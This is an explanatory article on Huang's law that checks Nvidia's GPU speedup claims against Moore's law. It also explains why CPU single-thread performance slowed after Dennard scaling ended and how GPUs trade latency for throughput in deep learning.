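# Huang's Law and the Shift from Single-Thread CPUs to Throughput-Oriented GPUs in Deep Learning

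## What Huang's law claims

Huang's law is the claim that graphics processors get faster at artificial intelligence (AI) work at a higher rate than Moore's law, the older rule about computer chips. It is named after Jensen Huang, chief executive and co-founder of Nvidia, the American company that designs many of the chips developers use to train neural networks. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) estimates that computing demand from large AI models doubles every 6 to 10 months. Developers can meet much of that demand by replacing old chips with new ones if chip speed doubles every year, but they have to buy many more chips if it takes two or three years to double.

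People often quote two versions of Huang's law interchangeably. In the strong version, GPU performance doubles about once a year. In the weak version, it "more than doubles" every two years. Over a decade, the strong version implies an improvement of about 1,000 times, while the weak version requires only more than 32 times.

### Processors, operations and Moore's law

A transistor is a tiny electrical switch, and a modern chip holds billions of them. In a central processing unit (CPU), the general-purpose processor in every computer, the transistors form a modest number of powerful cores, each of which runs a sequence of instructions as fast as it can. In a graphics processing unit (GPU), which engineers first developed to draw the images in video games, they form thousands of simple arithmetic units that work at the same time.

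This is a choice between latency and throughput. Latency is the time one operation or request takes, and throughput is the amount of work completed per second. A processor that takes one second per job and does 1,000 jobs one after another finishes in 1,000 seconds. A second processor that takes ten seconds per job but runs all 1,000 at once finishes in ten seconds. Its latency is ten times worse, but its throughput is 100 times better. The second design only helps if the jobs don't have to wait for each other's results.

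A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers. Training adjusts those numbers until the network does its task well, and inference is the use of the finished network. Both consist mostly of multiplications and additions. Engineers count each one as a floating-point operation, or FLOP, when it works on numbers with a fractional part, and they rate a chip by how many FLOPs it can do per second, written FLOP/s. A teraflop per second is a trillion FLOP/s. Specification sheets list a chip's peak performance, but real programs achieve only a share of it, called the utilisation.

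Moore's law describes the number of transistors on a chip, not any of these speeds. In 1965 Gordon Moore, then director of research at Fairchild Semiconductor and later a co-founder of Intel, observed that the number of components on a chip had doubled every year. In 1975 he revised the forecast to a doubling about every two years, which is what engineers now mean by the law. The popular figure of 18 months comes from David House, an Intel executive, who reasoned in 1975 that chip performance would double sooner than the transistor count because the transistors would also get faster.

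### The 2018 keynote

Huang made the original claim on March 27, 2018, at Nvidia's annual GPU Technology Conference in San Jose. He said that Nvidia's GPUs had sped up molecular dynamics simulations 25 times in five years, while Moore's law gives ten times over the same period. He called the difference "a supercharged law". The Chip Letter, a newsletter about the history of computer chips, has transcribed the passage from his *GTC 2018 Keynote*.

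The chart in Nvidia's published conference slides is based on measurements of eight scientific programs. Three of them (Amber, LAMMPS and NAMD) do molecular dynamics, a standard supercomputer task that simulates how atoms in a molecule or material move in small time steps. The others simulate such things as fusion plasmas, earthquakes and the behaviour of quarks. None of the eight trains or runs a neural network, so the figure that gave rise to Huang's law is not direct evidence about AI performance, which the law now describes.

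Yaniv Benami's *The AI Computing Company* (2018), a slide deck by an Nvidia sales manager, includes another copy of the chart that identifies the systems Nvidia compared. The line starts in 2013 with a server using the M2090 GPU and version 5.0 of CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its GPUs. It ends in 2018 with a server using the V100 GPU and CUDA 9.0. Nvidia's mathematical libraries also moved from version 5.0 to 9.0. Because both the chip and the software improved, a single ratio between the two servers doesn't show how much each contributed. The line is also steeper because it starts with a slower, older chip. Nvidia had launched the M2090's successor, the K20X, in late 2012.

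Huang openly acknowledged software's contribution and regarded it as the point. "This is an innovation about the entire stack," he told the conference, according to BigDATAwire's *Reporter's Notebook* (2018). Here, "stack" means everything from the chip through the system and its software to the finished application.

Other Nvidia staff quoted different rates at around the same time. In *A New Computing Era* (2017), a talk in Singapore, Nvidia fellow David Kirk put annual growth in GPU computing performance at a factor of 1.5, which compounds to 7.6 times in five years, less than a third of the figure Huang gave a few months later. Ian Buck, who ran Nvidia's accelerated computing business, gave a factor of 1.7 a year in BigDATAwire's *Nvidia Riding High as GPU Workloads and Capabilities Soar* (2018), published on the day of the keynote.

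Buck's figure of 1.7 times a year is hard to derive from the two comparisons he used to support it. He said that in 2006 an Nvidia GPU was 4 times as fast as a comparable CPU, and that in 2018 it was 20 times as fast as a comparable CPU node. The ratio therefore grew fivefold in twelve years, or about 14% a year. For GPU speed itself to have grown 1.7 times a year, the speed of the CPU node would have had to grow nearly 1.5 times a year. Perhaps Buck based the annual rate on another measurement. The ratio between a GPU's speed and a CPU's on one date is a different quantity from the growth of GPU speed over time, and Nvidia switches between the two rather freely in its presentations.

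### From a speech to a law

Tekla Perry named the law after Huang in an article for the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum. Her short summary, *Move Over Moore's Law, Make Way For Huang's Law* (Perry, 2018), reports a 25-times speedup over five years. It also reports Huang's view that it is time to count advances in architecture, interconnects (the links that carry data between chips), memory technology and algorithms, as well as circuits on a chip.

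Fudzilla's *Move over Moore's Law* (2018), a news item from the same week, reported that Nvidia's GPUs were 25 times faster than five years before, without mentioning the simulations. It also criticized Huang for "chucking lots of numbers about" and still not having come up with a law.

Huang's law became a claim about AI in September 2020, when Christopher Mims devoted a Wall Street Journal column to it. Slashdot's *'Huang's Law Is the New Moore's Law'* reproduces a long extract. Mims defined the law as the observation that the chips behind AI "more than double in performance every two years". Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, had told him that the performance of Nvidia's chips rose 317 times between November 2012 and May 2020 "for an important class of AI calculations". Mims calculated that this was more than a doubling every year. Doubling every two years would have produced only about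 a 13.5-fold increase over those seven and a half years.

Nvidia adopted the strong version. In the company blog post *NVIDIA Chief Scientist Highlights New AI Research in GTC Keynote*, Rick Merritt describes Huang's law as the prediction that GPUs will double AI performance every year, and quotes Dally as expecting it to hold "for the foreseeable future". A later post, *Heeding Huang's Law*, credits IEEE Spectrum with the name and applies it to Dally's figure of a thousandfold gain in a decade.

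Joel Hruska, a journalist at ExtremeTech, replied to Mims within days, disputing that there was a law at all. The Chip Letter sets out his three objections: Huang's law cannot exist independently of Moore's law, because GPUs also depend on better transistors; eight years of data is too short a record; and chip designers had been making the easy improvements first, so the pace would not last. The Chip Letter concedes much of the third objection and proposes a milder law, in which AI hardware improves faster than Moore's law, at first more than doubling every two years, but at a rate that falls with time. This may well be the most defensible version, but it is hard to refute because it doesn't specify how quickly the rate falls.

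### Doubling times

To compare claims that cover different periods, it helps to convert each one into a doubling time. If a quantity grows by a factor G over T years, its doubling time is

doubling time = T / log2(G)

where log2(G) is the number of doublings that it takes to reach G. A factor of 25 is 4.64 doublings. Five years divided by 4.64 gives 1.08 years, or about 13 months. A factor of 317 is 8.31 doublings, and from November 2012 to May 2020 is 7.5 years, so the doubling time is 0.90 years, just under 11 months.

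| Claim | Growth | Period | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU computing performance, Nvidia talk, 2017 | 1.5 times | 1 year | 1.71 years |
| GPU performance, Ian Buck, 2018 | 1.7 times | 1 year | 1.31 years |
| Scientific simulations, Huang's keynote, 2018 | 25 times | 5 years | 1.08 years |
| An AI calculation, Dally's figure, 2020 | 317 times | 7.5 years | 0.90 years |
| Moore's law as Huang stated it, 2018 | 10 times | 5 years | 1.51 years |
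| Moore's law for transistor counts, 1975 revision | 2 times | 2 years | 2 years |

All four Nvidia figures satisfy the weak version. Only Dally's satisfies the strong one outright, with Huang's a close miss.

The last two rows are inconsistent. Ten times in five years implies a doubling every 18 months, because 2 to the power 5/1.5 is 10.1. Huang's baseline was therefore House's forecast for performance, which he attributed to Moore. Moore's own two-year doubling gives 2 to the power 2.5, or 5.7 times. The error made Huang's margin smaller, since his simulations beat the 18-month baseline by a factor of 2.5 and would have beaten the two-year one by a factor of 4.4. Neither margin means much, because a transistor count does not measure speed. A chip with 5.7 times as many transistors may run a given program 5.7 times faster, or more, or hardly any faster.

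### AlexNet in 18 minutes

Huang gave a more dramatic figure in the same keynote, this time for AI. AlexNet is the image-recognition network that won the ImageNet contest in 2012 and set off the modern interest in deep learning. Alex Krizhevsky had needed six days to train it on two GTX 580s, graphics cards that Nvidia sold to video-game players. The DGX-2, a server Nvidia announced at the conference, could train it in 18 minutes, which Huang called "500 times faster".

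The claim's arithmetic is nearly right. Six days is 8,640 minutes, which is 480 times 18 minutes. But the DGX-2 contains 16 V100 GPUs, while Krizhevsky's machine had two cards, so the gain per GPU is about 60 times. This probably understates what one V100 could do alone, since GPUs that share a job lose some time exchanging results, and 16 of them lose more than two. If Huang's figure of 25 times for simulations is any guide, the chip's general speed cannot explain most of the gain per GPU. Better software must account for some of it, and so must the V100's tensor cores, which are built to multiply small matrices of 16-bit numbers. These units are very useful for neural networks but much less so for typical simulations.

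The doubling time also depends on the dates chosen. A factor of 60 over Huang's five years means a doubling every 0.85 years. But Nvidia launched the GTX 580 in November 2010, more than seven years before the keynote, and counting from then gives a doubling time of 1.25 years.

The DGX-2 cost $399,000, while a GTX 580 cost about $500 when new. The server therefore cost about 400 times as much as the two cards, for 480 times the speed. On these figures, the amount of training per dollar rose by only about 20% in five years. A reader who commented under Perry's summary made the same complaint at the time.

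That conclusion would be too harsh. The $399,000 covers a complete server, including CPUs, memory and a fast network between the GPUs, while the $1,000 covers only two cards. Nvidia also sold the V100's processor design on a desktop card, the Titan V, for about $3,000. If that card matched the 60-fold gain, it would have delivered roughly ten times as much training per dollar as the GTX 580. The DGX-2's price reflects what data centres would pay as well as what the chips cost to make.

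The gain is larger in energy than in price. Two GTX 580s, rated at 244 watts each, use about 70 kilowatt-hours in six days. The DGX-2 draws 10 kilowatts, so it uses 3 kilowatt-hours in 18 minutes, about 23 times less. Counting the rest of Krizhevsky's computer would make the gain larger. The same two machines training the same network therefore show gains of 480, 60, 23, 10 or 1.2 times, depending on what is measured, and each is a fair measure of some kind of progress.

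### What a testable version has to fix

Hruska proposed waiting until 2030, because if Huang's law is real, he wrote, it will still be real then. But this test only works if everyone agrees beforehand on what to measure.

A definition of Huang's law must specify the task, because the cited speedups come from different ones. Huang's 25 times came from running scientific programs, his 480 times from training a network, and Dally's 317 times from inference. Huang timed actual programs, whereas Dally's slides for MLSys, a conference on machine-learning systems, plot the rated peak performance of single chips. The definition must also specify which software improvements count. Perry's summary counts algorithms among the advances, while The Chip Letter leaves out improvements to the learning algorithms themselves. Those improvements are large, and the newsletter cites work by the AI company OpenAI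 in which the computation needed to match AlexNet halved every 16 months without new chips.

A version of the law also has to name a number format, meaning how many bits represent each number and how they are laid out. Arithmetic on fewer bits needs smaller circuits, so more circuits fit on a chip. Dally's curve begins with the K20X at 3.94 trillion operations per second on 32-bit floating-point numbers and ends with the A100 at 1,248 trillion on 8-bit integers. Whether an 8-bit operation is as useful as a 32-bit one depends on whether the network still produces good results. Benami's comparison of the V100 with its predecessor, the P100, shows how much the format can matter. The V100 is 12.5 times faster at the arithmetic for training, where it can use its tensor cores, but 1.5 times faster at ordinary 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic. It can fetch data from memory 1.2 times faster.

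The rate of improvement also depends on whether it is measured for one chip or a whole system. Benami's deck also has a chart headed "10X in 6 months", which shows the time to train a translation model called FAIRSEQ falling from 15 days on a DGX-1 in September 2017 to a day and a half on a DGX-2 in March 2018. Taken as a trend, that is a doubling in less than two months. Both servers use the V100, but the DGX-2 has 16 of them instead of eight, with twice the memory on each, a faster network between them and more recent software. Buyers of the DGX-2 got a real improvement, but the arithmetic units in each GPU were no faster than before.

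Finally, a claim about progress should state whether price and power stay constant. The subheading of Mims's column, reposted in the Lifeboat Foundation's *Huang's Law Is the New Moore's Law* (2020), said that under the old rule, Moore's law, the same dollar bought twice the computing power every 18 months. None of the usual wordings of Huang's law mentions price, so a company could satisfy it for a while by selling larger and more expensive chips. It could also let each chip draw more electricity, as Nvidia has done. A later version of Dally's chart, in slides on the website of the US National Academies, shows performance per chip increasing 5,000 times over 12 years and efficiency 1,250 times, which means that power per chip rose fourfold. With power held constant, the doubling time rises from 0.98 years to 1.17.

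## Why single-thread performance slowed: physics and the CPU record

Until the early 2000s, an ordinary program ran much faster on each new processor without being rewritten. Smaller transistors switched faster, so a core ran instructions faster. Around 2005 this mostly stopped. Designers still got more transistors every few years, in line with Moore's law, but heat kept them from raising the clock speed as before. Single-thread performance, the speed at which a processor runs one sequence of instructions, has grown slowly ever since.

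### Dennard scaling

A transistor in a logic chip uses energy mainly when it switches, because each switch charges or drains the wires and transistors that it drives. Their capacitance, C, is the amount of charge they hold per volt. The energy of one switch is proportional to C times the square of the supply voltage, V. If the circuit switches f times a second, then, leaving out a constant,

power = C × V² × f

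Chip makers could keep power under control for decades because all three terms change when a transistor shrinks. Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues worked out what happens when engineers reduce a transistor's dimensions and voltages by the same factor in *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions* (1974). Borkar and Chien's *The Future of Microprocessors* (2011) uses a factor of 0.7 for one generation of manufacturing, which is about two years.

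| Quantity | Calculation | After one generation |
|---|---|---|
| Area of a transistor | 0.7 × 0.7 | 0.49 |
| Capacitance, C | area ÷ insulator thickness = 0.49 ÷ 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Voltage, V | scaled with the dimensions | 0.7 |
| Frequency, f | 1 ÷ 0.7 | 1.43 |
| Energy per switch, C × V² | 0.7 × 0.49 | 0.34 |
| Power per transistor, C × V² × f | 0.34 × 1.43 | 0.49 |
| Power per unit of area | 0.49 ÷ 0.49 | 1 |

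Under Dennard scaling, halving a transistor's area also halves its power, so the power per unit of area stays the same. A chip of the same size can then hold twice as many transistors, each about 1.4 times as fast, without giving off more heat. In principle, it can do 2.8 times as much work.

Dennard's team at IBM also tested the rule. They made transistors with the insulating layer cut from 1,000 ångströms to 200, and found that the electrical curves of the large and small devices nearly matched once they rescaled voltage and current by the same factor of five. The one exception they found was the small current that flows through a transistor when it is supposed to be off, which did not scale. In 1974 this mainly worried designers of memory chips.

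### Leakage, voltage and heat

That exception eventually ended Dennard scaling. A transistor turns on when the voltage on its control terminal passes a certain level, the threshold voltage. Below the threshold, an energy barrier holds the electrons back, but heat gives a few of them enough energy to cross it. The number that cross depends exponentially on the barrier's height relative to the temperature, and shrinking the transistor doesn't lower the temperature.

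According to the National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011), this leakage grows about tenfold each time the threshold falls by 100 millivolts. Thresholds were once around 800 millivolts, where leakage was too small to matter. Lowering the threshold to 300 millivolts would multiply leakage by about 100,000. By what manufacturers call the 90-nanometre generation, leakage had become a noticeable part of a chip's total power, and designers largely stopped lowering the threshold.

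The supply voltage then largely stopped falling too. A transistor's speed depends on the gap between the supply voltage and the threshold voltage, so lowering only the supply voltage makes the chip slower. Horowitz, Alon and colleagues found in *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS* (2005) that from the mid-1990s the supply voltage had fallen in step with feature size, at roughly 10 volts per micrometre, down to about 1.3 volts at the 130-nanometre generation. After that it fell slowly, if at all.

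With V fixed, the table's factor for power per transistor becomes 0.7 × 1 × 1.43, or about 1. Since twice as many transistors fit in the same area, power per unit of area doubles with every generation.

Chips had no room for such an increase, because the fastest processors were already close to the limit for air cooling, which the National Research Council puts at about 130 watts per chip. Dennard scaling should have prevented this, but designers had raised clock speeds about twofold per generation instead of 1.4-fold by giving the processor less to do in each clock cycle. A cycle lasted 60 to 90 basic gate delays at the end of the 1980s, but only 12 to 25 by 2003–2004. Horowitz and colleagues found that power density had risen 30-fold since the mid-1980s, mostly because of such optimisations. Commercial microprocessors therefore never really had the constant power density of Dennard's theory,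 because their designers increased speed by more than the power savings from scaling could offset.

After voltages stopped falling, a designer with a fixed power budget could run half of the new chip's transistors at 1.4 times the old frequency, or all of them at 0.7 times the old frequency. Either option uses the same power as the old chip and does about 1.4 times as much work, half of what Dennard scaling would have allowed. The first option speeds up a single thread, but only if half of the transistors are enough to run it.

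### Why more transistors did not speed up one thread

A processor can also speed up a single thread by using instruction-level parallelism, the opportunity to work on several of the thread's instructions at once. A pipeline splits the handling of each instruction into stages so that a new instruction can start before the last one finishes. Out-of-order execution lets the core run later instructions whose inputs are ready while earlier ones wait for data.

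About a quarter of the instructions in typical programs are branches, which determine what the program does next, often based on a result the core hasn't computed yet. The core predicts the outcome and keeps working. If the prediction is wrong, it discards the work that followed the branch and goes back.

A core with a 15-stage pipeline that starts four instructions per cycle can have 60 instructions in progress, about 15 of them branches. If it predicts each branch with 95% accuracy, it gets all 15 right only 46% of the time (0.95^15 ≈ 0.46). Getting all 15 right 90% of the time requires 99.3% accuracy per branch. On an Intel Core i7 running a standard set of integer programs, about 19% of the instructions were wasted work.

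The circuits that make guesses use energy even when the guesses are correct. The National Research Council compares two Intel processors, the i486 and the much more complex Pentium 4, after removing the effect of better manufacturing. The Pentium 4 is about 6 times as fast but uses 23 times as much power, so each instruction uses about four times as much energy. This increase was tolerable while every new generation cut the energy per switch by two thirds.

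Memory delays also limited single-thread performance. Gelsinger (2001), in *Microprocessors for the New Millennium*, observed that processor clocks had become 50 times faster in a decade while the delay in reading from main memory had hardly changed. A read that once took as long as a few instructions now took as long as hundreds. Designers responded by devoting more of the chip to caches, small fast memories that hold recently used data. Caches use less power than logic but prevent only some of the waiting.

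Under Pollack's rule, named after the Intel engineer Fred Pollack, a core's performance grows as the square root of its complexity, measured by area or number of transistors. Gelsinger reports that a new Intel design typically delivered 1.4 times the performance of its predecessor for twice the area, when Intel made both in the same process. Doubling the speed of one thread therefore takes four times as many transistors, and a tenfold speedup takes 100 times as many. The rule is an empirical fit to Intel's past products, and the National Research Council gives a slightly higher figure of about 50% more performance per doubling of complexity. At either rate, a larger core delivers less performance per transistor.

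While Dennard scaling lasted, the poor return from enlarging the core didn't matter much. Borkar and Chien point out that doubling the transistors gave 1.4 times the performance through better design, and faster switching gave another 1.4 times, so performance nearly doubled every generation at constant power. When Dennard scaling ended, designers lost the gain from faster switching and every extra circuit added to the heat, so they had good reason to stop enlarging the core.

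### One large core or many small ones

Under Pollack's rule, a core's speed grows with the square root of its transistor count, so a core with a quarter of the transistors keeps half the speed. Suppose a chip has room for 16 units of logic. One core that uses all 16 runs a thread at speed 4. Sixteen cores of one unit each run a thread at speed 1, for a combined throughput of 16. The small cores therefore have four times the throughput of the large core in the same area and at roughly the same power, but each thread runs at a quarter of the speed. GPUs go much further in trading single-thread speed for throughput.

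Borkar's *Thousand Core Chips* (2007) compares three designs with 720 million logic transistors each: 12 large cores, 48 medium ones or 144 small ones. By Pollack's rule, a small core, with a twelfth of the transistors, runs at 0.29 times the speed of a large one. The 144 small cores can therefore do as much work as about 42 large ones, if all of them are in use.

Most programs can't keep 144 cores busy, since some of their steps have to wait for others. Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, gives the consequence. If a share s of a program's work is serial, meaning that only one core can work on it at a time, and N cores divide the rest evenly, then

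speedup = 1 / (s + (1 − s) / N)

For a program with 6.7% serial work on 16 cores, the denominator is 0.067 + 0.933/16 = 0.125, and the speedup is 8, so the serial work halves the ideal speedup of 16. With 20% serial work, six cores give a speedup of only 3. However many cores are added, the speedup cannot exceed 1/s, which is 15 in the first case and 5 in the second.

The law looks even worse for small cores, because they also run the serial part slowly. Multiplying the speedup by the speed of one core gives the performance of Borkar's three chips on a single program, relative to one large core:

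| Serial share of the program | 12 large cores | 48 medium cores | 144 small cores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 12.0 | 24.0 | 41.6 |
| 0.1% | 11.9 | 22.9 | 36.4 |
| 1% | 10.8 | 16.3 | 17.1 |
| 6.7% | 6.9 | 5.8 | 3.9 |
| 20% | 3.8 | 2.3 | 1.4 |

The chip with 144 small cores beats the one with 12 large cores only if less than about 2.3% of the work is serial. These figures favor the small cores, since the formula leaves out the time that cores spend exchanging data. But Amdahl's law describes a single program of fixed size. Borkar notes that small cores do much better when a computer runs many programs at once and can give each core a different one. This helps a web server with thousands of visitors, but not someone waiting for one spreadsheet to recalculate.

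The power limit that had led to multicore chips also constrained them. In 2011 the computer architect Sankaralingam projected that even the best multicore designs would speed up parallel programs by 14% a year, compared with a recent trend of 34%, or 3.7 times over ten years instead of about 18. On his conservative assumptions, shrinking transistors from 45 to 8 nanometres would fit 32 times as many on a chip but cut the power of each by a factor of only 4.5, so a chip could hold more cores than it could power at full speed.

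### What the benchmark record shows

The standard long-run record of CPU speed comes from John Hennessy and David Patterson, who won the Turing Award in 2017. *Fundamentals of Quantitative Design and Analysis* (2026), the first chapter of their textbook *Computer Architecture* (2025), now written with Christos Kozyrakis, charts the best integer scores from 1978 to 2022. The scores come from SPEC, an industry body whose benchmark suite times real programs such as compilers. Integer programs do mostly whole-number arithmetic and decision-making, so they are closer to everyday software than to neural networks.

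| Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1986 | 25% | 3.1 years |
| 1986–2003 | 52% | 1.7 years |
| 2003–2011 | 23% | 3.3 years |
| 2011–2015 | under 12% | over 6 years |
| 2015–2022 | 9% | 8.0 years |

Performance grew 52% a year in the fast period. The chapter attributes growth of about 35% a year to better semiconductor technology and the rest to better processor design. By 2003, design improvements had made processors 7.5 times faster than better technology alone would have. Both sources of growth then weakened. The top score rose about 15 times between 2003 and 2022, but would have risen nearly 2,900 times at the earlier rate.

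Clock speeds stalled more completely. The chart starts with a VAX-11/780 minicomputer at 5 megahertz, and the record machine of about 2003, an Intel Xeon, ran at 3.2 gigahertz, 640 times as fast. The last Xeon on the chart, almost two decades later, also has a base clock of 3.2 gigahertz, though it can reach 5.1 gigahertz for short periods. In 2001 Gelsinger had forecast a processor with a billion transistors running at 20 to 30 gigahertz in 2010. Processors reached a billion transistors on schedule, but the record machines of about 2010 ran at 3.3 gigahertz. The obstacle was power consumption, which Gelsinger had warned in the same talk would become impossibly large if existing trends continued.

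The SPEC series has several weaknesses as a measure of single-thread performance. SPEC has issued six versions of its suite since 1989, so the textbook has to link them using computers with scores on two versions. More seriously, since 2007 the fastest entries have used compilers that automatically spread parts of a program over several cores. Some of the growth since then therefore comes from using multiple cores, and the true single-thread rate was probably lower than the rate in the table. The chart also uses the best score each year regardless of the machine's price or power consumption, and it includes no Apple processors.

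Other estimates from the time differ widely. *A Look Back at Single-Threaded CPU Performance* (2012), a programmer's blog post, reports that Nvidia's Bill Dally had predicted growth of 19% a year but later put the actual figure closer to 5%. It also cites a graph from AMD's Chuck Moore in which single-thread performance had recently begun to fall. The blogger thought both estimates were too low and went back to the SPEC results. The choice of estimate greatly affects any comparison with GPUs. Over the eight years from 2003, growth of 5% a year compounds to 1.5 times, and growth of 23% to 5.2 times.

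The textbook's seventh edition, published in November 2025, still gives 9% a year as the current rate. At that pace a CPU gets 2.4 times faster in a decade, while the weak version of Huang's law requires a GPU to get more than 32 times faster. But this compares one CPU thread with the throughput of a whole GPU, and a fairer comparison would count all the CPU's cores, at least for work that can use them.

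Growth in transistor counts has slowed as well, though by how much depends on the chip. The textbook extrapolates from an Intel processor in its 2010 edition, which had 1.17 billion transistors, and finds that Moore's law would have led to 106 billion by 2022. Apple's M2 had 20 billion, about a fifth of that. But the M2 is a fairly small chip for laptops and tablets, and Nvidia's H100, a far larger chip announced in the same year, has 80 billion. Part of the shortfall therefore comes from the choice of example.

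### Koomey's law

Growth in energy efficiency slowed less than growth in single-thread speed. Jonathan Koomey, an energy researcher, found in 2010 that the number of computations a computer could do per joule had doubled about every 1.57 years since the 1950s, a trend known as Koomey's law. When he and Samuel Naffziger re-examined the data in 2016, they found a doubling time of about 2.6 years after 2000. This slowdown reduces the gain over a decade from about 80-fold to 14-fold.

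New Space Economy's *the long tug of war between computing power and energy* (2026) cites a 2024 study that found a doubling every 2.29 years in high-performance machines between 2008 and 2023. The study covers a different class of computer, and many recent supercomputers get most of their speed from GPUs, so it doesn't show that CPUs have recovered. Koomey's series also describes computers working at full output, whereas most personal computers are idle much of the time.

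Even the slower rate, a doubling every 2.6 years, is about three times as fast as the eight-year doubling of the SPEC scores. Koomey's measure includes the work of all the cores in a machine, while a single thread can use only one. Most of the improvement since 2005 has therefore benefited only programs that can divide their work among many cores.

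## How GPUs trade latency for throughput, and why neural networks suit them

Unlike CPU designers, GPU designers can assume that thousands of independent pieces of work will be available at any moment, so they leave out most of the circuits that help a single piece finish sooner.

### How CPUs and GPUs use their transistors

The caches, branch predictors and out-of-order logic in a CPU core help keep one thread from waiting, but they take up a lot of space. In lecture slides on GPU architecture, Black-Schaffer notes that caches fill most of an eight-core Intel server chip from 2010, and that only a very small part of the chip computes anything. According to Nvidia's *Introduction* to GPU programming, CPUs use more transistors for caches and for directing the flow of instructions, and GPUs use more for arithmetic. A CPU runs a few tens of threads at once, while a GPU runs thousands.

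In a round-number example from Black-Schaffer's slides, four large CPU cores execute 24 billion instructions per second and 64 small GPU cores execute 96 billion, though each small core is only a quarter as fast as a large one. Pollack's rule gave the same ratios of per-core speed and total throughput for one large core and 16 small ones.

Current chips take this trade much further. In *Introduction to CUDA Performance Optimization*, a tutorial, the Nvidia engineers Elafrou and Collignon (2024) describe a chip from the H100's generation. It has 132 streaming multiprocessors (SMs), which roughly correspond to CPU cores. Each SM has four tensor cores and 128 units for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, so the chip has 16,896 of these units. Elafrou and Collignon assume that an instruction that needs the previous one's result can start four cycles after it. A program that is one long chain of such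 instructions would therefore use one of the 16,896 units a quarter of the time, or about one part in 68,000 of the chip's ordinary arithmetic capacity.

Each SM also has 65,536 registers, which hold the numbers its threads are working on. They total 256 kilobytes per SM and about 34 megabytes across the chip, whereas a CPU core has at most a few tens of kilobytes of registers. An SM needs so many because it holds the state of up to 2,048 threads at once, which comes to 270,336 threads across the whole H100.

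GPUs have caches too, but use them differently from CPUs. The H100's largest, the L2 cache, holds 50 megabytes, or less than 200 bytes for each thread on a full chip. That is too little to keep every thread's data close by, as a CPU's cache tries to do. Elafrou and Thomas Collignon recommend it mainly for data that many threads share and for smoothing out irregular reads. Black-Schaffer's slides, which describe GPU cores with no caches, are out of date on this point. Chips and Cheese's *Nvidia's B200*, a set of measurements on the H100's successor, lists 40 megabytes of L2 cache for the A100, 50 for the H100 and 126 for the B200.

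### Threads in groups of 32

A function that runs on a GPU is called a kernel. The programmer writes it as instructions for one thread, and launching it starts many threads, often millions, each with its own number. When a kernel adds two long lists, for instance, thread 5 adds the fifth pair of entries, thread 6 adds the sixth, and so on.

Nvidia's *Programming Model* explains that the programmer divides these threads into blocks, and each block runs on one SM. With some exceptions, no block may depend on another block's results, so the chip can run the blocks in any order. A kernel written for a chip with ten SMs can therefore use a hundred without changes, as long as it has enough blocks. This lets Nvidia speed up existing programs by adding SMs, whereas CPU makers could not speed up single-threaded programs by adding cores.

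Within a block, the SM handles threads in warps, groups of 32 that execute the same instruction at the same time on different numbers. The SM fetches and decodes that instruction once for all 32 threads, so 32 arithmetic units can share one set of control circuits. This leaves more chip area for arithmetic.

The saving has a drawback when a program branches. If some threads in a warp take one path and the rest take another, the warp runs through both paths, and the hardware switches off the threads that don't belong on the current one. In a simplified example from Elafrou and Collignon with eight threads, three threads need a path of three instructions and five need a path of two. Together the paths take five instruction slots for each of the eight threads, or 40 slots, of which only 3 × 3 + 5 × 2 = 19 do useful work. If all 32 threads of a real warp took different paths of equal length,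 the warp would run at 1/32 of its full speed. Threads in different warps can take different paths without this loss.

Incomplete warps also waste capacity. In the same tutorial, a program that adds two lists of 1,000 numbers in ten blocks of 100 threads uses 78% of the available slots, because each block needs four warps and the last warp has only four threads. Eight blocks of 128 threads use 98%.

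Divergent branches rarely slow neural networks. A layer applies the same operations to every number, whatever its value. Even the common step that replaces negative numbers with zero needs no branch, because the chip can take the larger of the number and zero in one instruction. Programs that follow a different route for each piece of data, such as a compiler or a chess engine's search, are much less suited to warps.

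### Hiding the wait for memory

A single GPU thread waits a long time for data. Luo, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting the NVIDIA Hopper Architecture through Microbenchmarking and Multiple Level Analysis*, timed reads on the H800, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market. Each read returned the address of the next, so no two reads could overlap. A read took 33 clock cycles from the nearest cache, between 265 and 502 from the L2 cache, depending on which half held the data, and 656 from main memory. A read from a CPU's nearest cache typically takes four or five cycles.

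A CPU core is designed to avoid such waits, but an SM fills them with work from other warps. Each SM has four schedulers, each holding up to 16 warps. In every cycle, each scheduler picks one warp that is ready and issues that warp's next instruction. Warps still waiting for data stay where they are.

Elafrou and Thomas Collignon count the cycles for a kernel that computes c + a × b for long lists of numbers. A warp issues three reads in three cycles, for a, b and c. It then waits for main memory, which they assume takes about 1,000 cycles. When the data arrive, it multiplies and adds in one instruction and stores the result four cycles later. If it were the only warp on its scheduler, it would issue five instructions in 1,006 cycles. If there are other warps, the scheduler issues their reads during the wait.

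Switching between warps takes no time because every warp's registers stay on the chip until the warp finishes. When a CPU's operating system switches threads, it has to save one thread's registers to memory and load another's.

Even 16 warps would issue only 80 instructions in those roughly 1,000 cycles, leaving more than 90% of the issue slots empty. When a kernel does this little with each number, its threads can't keep the arithmetic units busy, and the best they can do is keep the memory busy.

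### How much data has to be in flight

Little's law, a result from the study of queues, gives the number of threads or reads this takes. For memory it is

data in flight = bandwidth × latency

where bandwidth is the number of bytes the memory delivers per second, and data in flight are the bytes that threads have requested but not yet received. Elafrou and Thomas Collignon explain the law with an escalator that has room for one person per step. A new step arrives every 2 seconds and the ride takes 40 seconds, so a full escalator carries 20 people and delivers one every 2 seconds. If each person waits for the previous rider to get off, it delivers one every 40 seconds, though the ride is no slower.

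Manjunath and Ramachandra M (2026), in *Concurrency Response of Plain Global Loads on the NVIDIA H100*, measured a latency of about 353 nanoseconds for the H100's main memory, whose rated bandwidth is 3,350 gigabytes per second. Using all of that bandwidth requires 1.18 megabytes of reads in progress at once, or about 9 kilobytes per SM. A single thread that reads one 4-byte number at a time would get 11 megabytes per second, about 1/300,000 of the rated bandwidth. If all 270,336 threads on a full chip have one such read in progress, together they reach 91% of the required 1.18 megabytes.

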